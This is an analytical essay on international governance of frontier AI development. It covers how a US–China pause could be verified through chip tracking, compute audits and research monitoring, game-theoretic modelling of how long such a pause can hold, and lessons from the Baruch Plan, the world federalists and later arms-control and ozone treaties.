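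A world government would reduce the fear that one country will use AI to conquer or dominate another, but it would do less about the other reasons for racing.

| Part of the race | What a world government would probably do to it |
|---|---|
| Fear that a rival state will gain a decisive advantage | Remove it, provided that no member could defy the authority or hide a project from it |
| The argument that regulation would help a foreign rival | Remove it |
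| Competition for customers, investors and talent | Move it inside one legal system, where it would continue unless the government acted |
| Rivalry between regions and agencies | Move it inside, with less reason to fear attack |
| The struggle to control the most powerful AI | Make it worse if one board controlled a single project, since the loser would have no independent state to fall back on |
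| Legal barriers to a joint slowdown by companies | Make them worse if it applied strict antitrust law everywhere and set no limits of its own |

How much these changes would slow AI depends on why people are racing. If American companies hurry, and Washington lets them, mainly out of fear of China, a common authority could make a large difference. If the main reason is profit, the authority would have to regulate the companies much as a national government could, and the American record gives little reason to think it would. The companies' conduct suggests that profit matters a great deal, while officials' statements suggest that fear of China helps keep regulation weak.

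The US and Chinese governments already have the power to license, tax, merge or stop AI projects on their own territory. If both used it, they could control most of the leading AI developers without creating a world government. But each would need to know that the other was doing the same.

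## Whether an agreement can be checked and enforced without a world government

If the United States and China each restrained their own AI companies, each would need to verify that the other was doing so. Verification would have to cover chips, data centres, training runs and the research that makes training cheaper. Most proposals concentrate on chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives several reasons for this, including that advanced AI needs enormous computing power and that large data centres are much easier to spot than data or algorithms.

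In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI agreements could be verified even if training were spread across small sites and algorithms improved quickly. They concluded that nobody can yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious work could probably make it possible. They expect compliance with rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify.

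| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, chip counts and cameras | Chips that disappear from a declared site | Sites that nobody declared | Immediately |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips on their way to a secret site | Chips sold before the agreement | Now, with access to the factories |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or well-hidden ones | Now |
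| Audits of what chips compute | Secret training at a declared site | Anything at a hidden site | In one to several years |
| Devices built into chips | Forbidden uses, or chips in the wrong place | Older chips, and tampering by the chipmaker | Partly now, but new features would take several years |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal teams | Now, with uncertain results |

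### Finding the chips

Each country would first declare its AI chips. Inspectors would then count them and install cameras to make sure nobody removed or swapped any. *Introducing Plan A* goes further and proposes moving almost all chips to licensed data centres that the other side could audit.

New chips would be fairly easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track each chip until it reached a monitored data centre. They would need the same access to China's chip factories.

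Chips that people already own are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the data centres Epoch AI had located held only 15 per cent of the total.

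Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A state might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 chips, although it would be difficult.

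How much a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit on computation. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them could exceed the MIRI agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three days. A site with 100 would need about ten months. Two other proposals set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>, and the site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it. A low limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but inspectors have to account for nearly every chip to enforce it, because looking for large buildings isn't enough.

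*Plan A* estimates that the United States could be confident of accounting for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team disagreed about secret projects and that its estimates remain very uncertain.

### Checking what the chips do

A company could train a forbidden model inside a declared data centre while claiming to serve customers. One way to catch this is to attach recording devices, called network taps, to the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data that enters or leaves a group of chips for auditors to check later. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would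 be harder.

Auditors could then rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs to see whether the results matched. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system, which engineers could add to existing data centres. Random checks catch large violations more reliably than small ones. If auditors reran one job in 1,000, a violation that needed 10,000 forbidden jobs would have less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping detection, while one that needed only 100 would escape about 90 per cent of the time.

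Another method would limit how fast each rack of chips can send data, which would slow training a model much more than running one. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge updates, while a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. At 10 megabytes per second, an update of a trillion bytes would take more than a day to send. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from running.

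This would work less well if developers learned to train models with less communication. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model's. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training a leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

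Devices built into the chips could provide the most detailed information. Some leading chips can already process data without revealing it to their operator and prove which program they ran. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new features, because Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to cooperate, replacing enough older chips would take years, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They think separate devices outside the chips could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work.

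Supporters disagree about how much verification technology must exist before an agreement can start. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology is one to two years away, while Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Under their draft, a state that could not show what its chips were doing would have to switch them off, and inspectors can check that chips are off without new technology. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise lets countries keep using AI chips only under supervision that can show the use is safe. A halt could therefore begin without better verification, though better verification would let more of the world's AI keep running during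 the halt.

### Checking research

Research leaves far fewer traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improved methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need a larger test, which would be easier to detect.

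Few people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so they are easier to watch than ideas are. Scher lists 28 ways to detect, monitor or discourage forbidden research. Inspectors could, for example, work full-time inside AI companies and use AI to review code. Governments could also reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

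Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. That estimate is much more convincing for companies and universities than for a secret government project, whose staff would have little reason to fear their own country's law.

AI could make this kind of monitoring less useful. A secret project that used AIs as researchers would need fewer people who might reveal it, and it could easily copy the AIs. But inspectors could monitor AIs much more closely than they could monitor people, and without violating anyone's privacy.

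### Why checking gets harder

If better algorithms continue to cut the computation needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Hardware that now fills a building recognisable in satellite images would then fit in little more than a shipping container, and better chips would reduce the space needed further.

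Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first. Inspectors can still monitor each declared chip and track new ones from the factory, but they must search for hidden sites among a growing number of ordinary buildings. A ban on research would slow this trend. Publishing research, as Plan A proposes, would let any secret project use the improvements.

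A search can never prove that nothing is hidden. Harack and colleagues contrast proving that a capability does not exist with proving that it does, which a state can do by demonstrating it. At best, inspectors can account for so many chips that any secret project would have to be small.

### Inspection and secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the inspections it needs can make states less safe. Inspectors must see enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. If the rival needs more access than the state can safely give, the two states can't reach an agreement, even if both want the limits.

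Harack and colleagues apply this argument to AI. An inspector who examines a training run might learn a company's most valuable methods, and a list of every chip's location would help an enemy choose targets. Iraq's ruler Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to overthrow him. The trade-off is less severe when spies have already discovered most of what inspectors would see.

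Cryptography could help auditors check a data centre's work without seeing its secrets. The data centre would produce a short code from the data used in each job. The code would reveal nothing about the data, but changing the data later would change the code. When auditors chose a job to check, its operator would send the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code, test whether the job was legal and report only the result. Nobody has built such a neutral data centre for two rival powers, and a flaw in its security could expose the secrets of both.

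Friedman objects that such systems still depend on trust. Each country must trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes, and must believe that the other will not use inspections to spy. He is right that technology cannot remove the need for trust, but it can reduce that need. For example, two rivals might agree to test a small device together even if neither would show the other its code.

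Plan A would weaken the trade-off differently, by making most AI research public. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this would make many rules almost trivial to check. Today METR has to show in advance why each piece of information it wants to publish matters for safety, and companies can remove sensitive material from its reports. But openness on the scale of Plan A would destroy valuable trade secrets, so the employee expects to have to settle for outside audits.

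Verifying a complete halt would reveal the fewest secrets, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without knowing what it used to do. An agreement that lets AI continue under detailed rules would preserve more of AI's benefits but require much more intrusive checks.

### How long a pause can last

Even good inspections are useless if they reveal a breach too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either can secretly break the pause.

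At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader by cheating. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries double their compute every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later would catch up faster, even though the leader is just as far ahead.

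Each country has the same payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It races, and its rival pauses without responding in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0.6 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma under the following assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and the two share control equally unless one gets ahead by racing alone. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

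Gan then works out how much time the countries need to respond:

1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a probability p of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This equals the 2.5 from cooperating when p is about 32 per cent, so detection does not have to be certain.
2. Suppose inspections uncover a breach at an average rate of m times per month. The chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>, which reaches 32 per cent when m × w is about 0.383. If the response window is half as long, inspections must be twice as intensive.
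3. Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, which makes 0.0556 the highest acceptable value of m. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Does cooperation hold? |
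|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the necessary monitoring would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race.

Several changes would move this date.

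| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, learns nothing from it and is still six months behind | Never |

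Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. In Gan's illustration, it reduces the risk of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of cooperation to about 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and the countries willing to pay more for monitoring.

#### What the model assumes

The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation and that a country that starts cheating cannot stop. Gan leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman describe. Including it would reduce the gain from cooperation and make the date earlier.

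In Gan's model, a follower that overtakes the paused leader wins a decisive advantage. But in Gan's example, the leader would restart after the planned 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The model therefore fits a world in which one side could use even a temporary lead to dominate the other. Gan's main example also assumes that the window for catching a breach by the leader stays at 12 months. If that window shrank as compute grew, cooperation might hold only until month 12.4.

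The minimum level of monitoring would also leave many people uneasy, because an attempt to cheat would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. By this calculation, a rational government would not try, but one that misjudged its chances might.

#### A five-year pause

Plan A would pause development for five years. If compute kept doubling every six months, Gan's equations imply that catch-up time would fall to about two months by the start of the fifth year. For cooperation to hold that long, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

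But this calculation assumes that the cheating country uses its normal national research programme, which would be very hard to hide if inspectors were watching nearly every chip. Plan A estimates that China could hide at most 1.5 per cent of its compute. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so if the country could use only that share, its own research would run at about 12 per cent of its usual speed. Catch-up time would then start at about two years and stay above 6.89 months until well into the fifth year. This assumes a small secret project could learn from the leader as quickly as a large one. If it learned more slowly, the pause could last longer.

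A five-year pause is therefore much more plausible if inspectors track chips well from the beginning. Limiting chip production, as the MIRI agreement would, could help even more, because in the model catch-up time falls only as compute grows. In reality, better algorithms would also shorten catch-up time, unless the agreement stopped that research too.

### Punishing a breach

In Gan's model, the only punishment for breaking the agreement is that the other country starts racing again. This threat works only if that country would carry it out. With the payoffs above it would, because when its rival races, racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6.

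Fear of catastrophe makes both countries want an agreement, but too much fear can make it harder to enforce by threatening to race. In one version Gan tests, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let its rival go ahead than join in, and the rival knows this, so the threat is not believable until 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Cooperation holds from then until month 10.4.

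Sanctions avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to build dangerous AI. Cutting off trade or chip supplies could badly hurt a country that cheated over several years, but might do little if other countries had only six months to respond. A country that expected a decisive advantage might also accept years of sanctions to get it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Their reputations are most valuable if trade with other countries will still matter to them once they have advanced AI, which Finke considers uncertain.

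A faster option would be to give each country the power to halt the other's chips. The chips would need regular electronic permission from both governments, and either could stop them by withholding it. This would punish cheating without starting a race or bombing a data centre. It could shut down the declared data centres on which the cheating country's wider economy relied, but not any chips that country had kept outside the system.

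The same power would be dangerous in an unrelated dispute, such as a quarrel over Taiwan, because a government could threaten to switch off its rival's hospitals and banks. Hackers might also steal the keys. Each country would probably refuse to include its military chips, which would leave a large gap. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist.

Governments could lose time arguing over whether a breach had occurred, whatever the punishment. A country accused of cheating might blame a broken camera or claim that a training run was permitted. Agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence and on an automatic first response would save some of that time. In Gan's example, each month of delay in resuming development shortens the period of cooperation by about four months.

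### Leaving an agreement

A country can also withdraw legally instead of breaking its promises. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. If the members could not accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

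Finke chose four months in case a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the leaders and began building a data centre. The members would then need time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Finke's four months is shorter than the six months in the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and much shorter than the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

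A short notice period for withdrawal lets members respond sooner to countries outside the agreement, but gives them less time to prepare when another member leaves. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breach, because the other side learns of it immediately and could restart AI development on the same day as the country that left. The greater danger is that a country cheats first and gives notice only when it is nearly ready. Inspections would therefore have to continue during the notice period, and the agreement could require members to keep their chips in monitored data centres until the period ended.

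The fixed term creates a similar problem, because companies that expected the limits to end after five years could spend the last year preparing to race. Finke's extension would help only if the members agreed to it. If the members could not write reliable conditions for ending the pause, the country most eager to resume could let the agreement expire.

### What a world government would add

A world government could forbid members to leave, settle disputes over evidence and act without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. In Gan's example, cooperation would last until month 18.9 if a world government could respond immediately, instead of month 10.9 if the two countries needed two months to respond. But halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation by even more, without requiring a new government.

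A world government would have a clearer right to inspect, though treaties can grant strong rights too. Scher notes that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the inspected country may not refuse, but that no member has ever made such a demand. A world government with its own police might be more willing to use this power, but officials in a powerful member country could still hide a project from it.

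Countries would have less to fear from inspections if a world government had replaced their armies, because there would be no foreign military to exploit what the inspectors learned. Inspections by an authority over AI alone would still carry this risk, since its members would still have rival armies and spies.

Either kind of authority would need the same chip counts, audits and searches as a treaty between the two powers. A legal monopoly on advanced AI would not help it find a container of chips in a warehouse or a method that someone had developed on eight processors. People would also need to know that the authority was not building forbidden AI itself. Under a treaty, the United States and China would have good reason to inspect each other, but a true world government would have no equal to inspect it.

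## What past attempts at world control achieved

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of the technology behind them. The offer failed, but it is the closest that great powers have come to putting a dangerous technology under a world authority, so it is the best evidence of how achievable one might be. Later, less ambitious agreements often achieved more.

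### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating, because he expected an arms race. Neither leader took his advice. The idea of international control spread quickly after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work on it.

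A board of five drafted an American proposal in about seven weeks. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and a telephone company. Historians usually call the proposal the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. They argued that atomic power and bombs require much the same work for most of the way, so inspectors would have to know as much about every plant as its operators did. One type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for other people's lies, and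 countries would resent the prying. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

The board proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs, and would do its own research on explosives. Countries could still run power stations with fuel from the authority. Inspection would be much simpler, because any national plant of the forbidden kind would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. MAGIC, the proposed monopoly on advanced AI, follows the same reasoning.

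The proposal depended on atomic energy requiring uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if anyone could get atomic energy from "clay or iron". The proposal also depended on the mistaken belief that the authority could treat fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

#### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher and friendlier to business, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which examines the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. Under his version, private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to escape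 it.

In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch defended removing the veto because responses to violations had to be fast. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and "the bomb does not wait upon debate." Supporters of an AI agreement today also worry about having little time to respond.

Several Americans thought the dispute over the veto was a distraction. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, added that the other members could then do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. They were probably right, because no vote could have made it safe to punish the Soviet Union. Removing the veto was the part of the plan that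 most resembled world government, and it became the main public dispute even though it would have added little enforcement.

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The United States could keep making bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits near the start. Wallace pointed out that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Washington was asking Moscow to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

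The Soviet proposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch spoke, kept the veto and reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, members would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone had shown that the checks worked.

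#### How close it came

The two governments seemed to move closer later that year. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December Gromyko accepted that the inspecting body could make everyday decisions by majority vote. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the American principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the American newspaper article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left.

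The two sides were far from a deal. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American government had also lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for its propaganda value. The General Assembly endorsed the American plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, but this did not end the deadlock, because the Soviet Union could veto the report in the Security Council. The commission suspended its meetings in July 1949 after deciding that more discussion would serve "no useful purpose", according to the Northern Advocate's *Atomic Commission Suspends Activities* (1949). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads.

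Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. American planners wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. Stalin did not greatly fear the bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. One of his scientific advisers expected that the United States would in practice control any international authority. Soviet leaders would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government as a threat to their regime.

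Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. A different result would have required a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, equal military strength, or leaders who cared far more about the long-term danger.

This history is hard to turn into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After a single failure, it gives the next attempt a one in three chance of success. If earlier proposals for international control of aviation, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the next closest case, count as a second failure, the chance falls to one in four. These figures depend more on the rule's assumptions than on the historical record. The causes of the failure are better evidence, and some of them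 are weaker today. For example, the American lead in AI is only months, so Washington has less reason to assume that it can stay ahead without an agreement.

### The world federalists

The Baruch Plan would have controlled one technology, whereas the world federalists wanted a government that could prevent war itself. In the United States, five of their groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which claimed 30,000 or 40,000 members by June 1949, according to Hal Draper's *World Government: Road to Lasting Peace?* (1949). In November 1948 its vice-president, Vernon Nash, told students that there would be a functioning world government within three years if the world could avoid war until then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Three Year Truce Gives Permanent Peace* (1948).

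The movement had more political success than one might expect from its membership. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* lists six states, including California and Florida, whose legislatures called for a constitutional amendment that would let the United States join a world federal government. In October 1949 a House committee held two days of hearings on a resolution to develop the United Nations into a world federation. A Senate subcommittee held longer hearings early the next year. By then it had at least eight resolutions before it, according to *Congress and Proposals for International Government* (1950).

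Congress adopted none of them, and they would only have stated an aim of American policy. Their number also reflected disagreement, since some called for a world federation and others for a regional one. The journalist Clarence Streit wanted a union of democracies, which would have excluded the Soviet Union much as Amodei's proposed coalition would exclude China. The Soviet Union had no comparable movement. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists told Albert Einstein, who supported world government, that the idea served the interests of American capitalism.

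The Korean War began in June 1950, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists made loyalty to anything above the nation look suspicious. The movement never recovered its influence. Connecticut's House has since voted unanimously to withdraw the state's request.

Some people were willing to use force to achieve international control. Ely Culbertson, who founded a committee to reform the United Nations, favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. Washington never issued such an ultimatum, but Rousseau's worry about the violence of creating a federation was therefore realistic in the 1940s.

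### What narrower agreements did

Later governments had more success when they limited one danger at a time and left most of their sovereignty alone.

| Agreement | What it limits | How members check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised powers | International inspectors account for nuclear material | Nine states now have the bomb, far fewer than many people feared. |
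| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | It has no inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme. |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Reports on production and trade, and measurements of the air | Members phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. |
| START treaties (1991–2026) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Both sides made deep cuts, but the last treaty expired in 2026. |

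#### Inspectors and the bomb

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is part of the reason the number stayed much lower, but many countries also had little need for a bomb because the United States or the Soviet Union protected them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

The inspectors' record is mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a uranium enrichment programme from them, mainly by working at sites it had not declared. They did better in North Korea, where their measurements in 1992 suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, changed its mind, then left in 2003, though Finke notes that many other members do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. It tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors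 had given 14 years of warning, but no government was willing to go to war over it.

Barnard and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about inspection in countries that had mostly decided to do without the bomb. They were more accurate about governments determined to get one, and a great power that wanted superintelligence would probably behave more like those governments.

#### A ban without inspectors

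The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. No member has ever withdrawn from the convention, but a government that wants biological weapons has little reason to withdraw when it can remain a member and secretly break the rules.

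The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention did not start a new race. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from two decades of cheating. If a secret AI project could give a country such an advantage, an agreement with such weak checks would be far more dangerous.

#### The ozone treaty

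The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to study damage to the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that caused it. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in those chemicals, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Members restricted trade with countries that did not join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money to help them do so, and chemical companies could sell substitutes.

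Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Foreign scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves nothing in the air for them to measure.

#### START and its end

The START treaties worked well for many years because the United States and Russia could count each other's missiles, bombers and submarines. New START, the last of them, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the rules, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit.

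New START ended because relations between the United States and Russia had collapsed and no higher authority could keep the treaty in force, not because of a technical failure. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in a similar way in 2002, when the United States decided that it needed protection from other enemies and withdrew. A world government might have held both countries to the treaties, but neither would have accepted one.

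Finke examined eight treaties or pairs of treaties and found that none specified the conditions under which it would no longer be needed. An AI pause meant to last until researchers solved alignment would therefore have no precedent among them.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

The more successful agreements share several features, but there are few cases, and it is easy to find something in common among treaties already known to have lasted. Governments also tend to sign treaties they expect to be easy to keep, which makes the signed ones look more effective than treaties in general would be. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the result in 1946, so they focus more on how people made decisions than on the outcome.

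Agreement is easier when few parties are needed. START required only two, and AI has two leading states and a small number of advanced chipmakers. But having few parties is not enough, since the same two governments that agreed on START had earlier failed to agree on the Baruch Plan. AI also differs from nuclear work in its early decades, which governments controlled, because private companies do most of the work.

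Treaties have worked best when they limited things that outsiders could count, such as missile silos, rather than things that are easy to hide, such as germs. AI chips are easier to count than research methods. A trained model may be harder to control than either, because its owner can promise to delete it and keep a copy. The amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1946, while the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling. AI could therefore become the case Barnard and colleagues feared, in which a dangerous product can be made from materials everyone has.

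Countries give things up more readily when they get something in return. The ozone treaty let them switch to substitute chemicals, and the NPT offered help with nuclear power. Existing AI models are a partial equivalent because they could stay in use during a halt, but a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars would not consider them a substitute, and military planners might not either. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, so a superpower could agree to cuts without becoming much weaker. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

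Progress on international agreements has often followed soon after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis preceded the Moscow–Washington hotline and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the discovery of the ozone hole preceded the Montreal Protocol. But a scare can also make a weapon more attractive. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced many Americans that atomic weapons needed international control, but it also led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme. An AI accident might frighten both governments, but a successful AI attack on an enemy would also show them what they could gain from using AI as a weapon. AI's dangers are also harder to picture in advance than those of nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed two cities.

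Many agreements have required some members to accept an inferior position. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. Weaker states and protected allies mostly accepted this, but France and China refused to join until 1992, long after they had their own bombs. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. This history suggests that China would not accept for long an agreement that made an American lead in AI permanent. The two countries are closer in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946, which should make an equal bargain easier to design.

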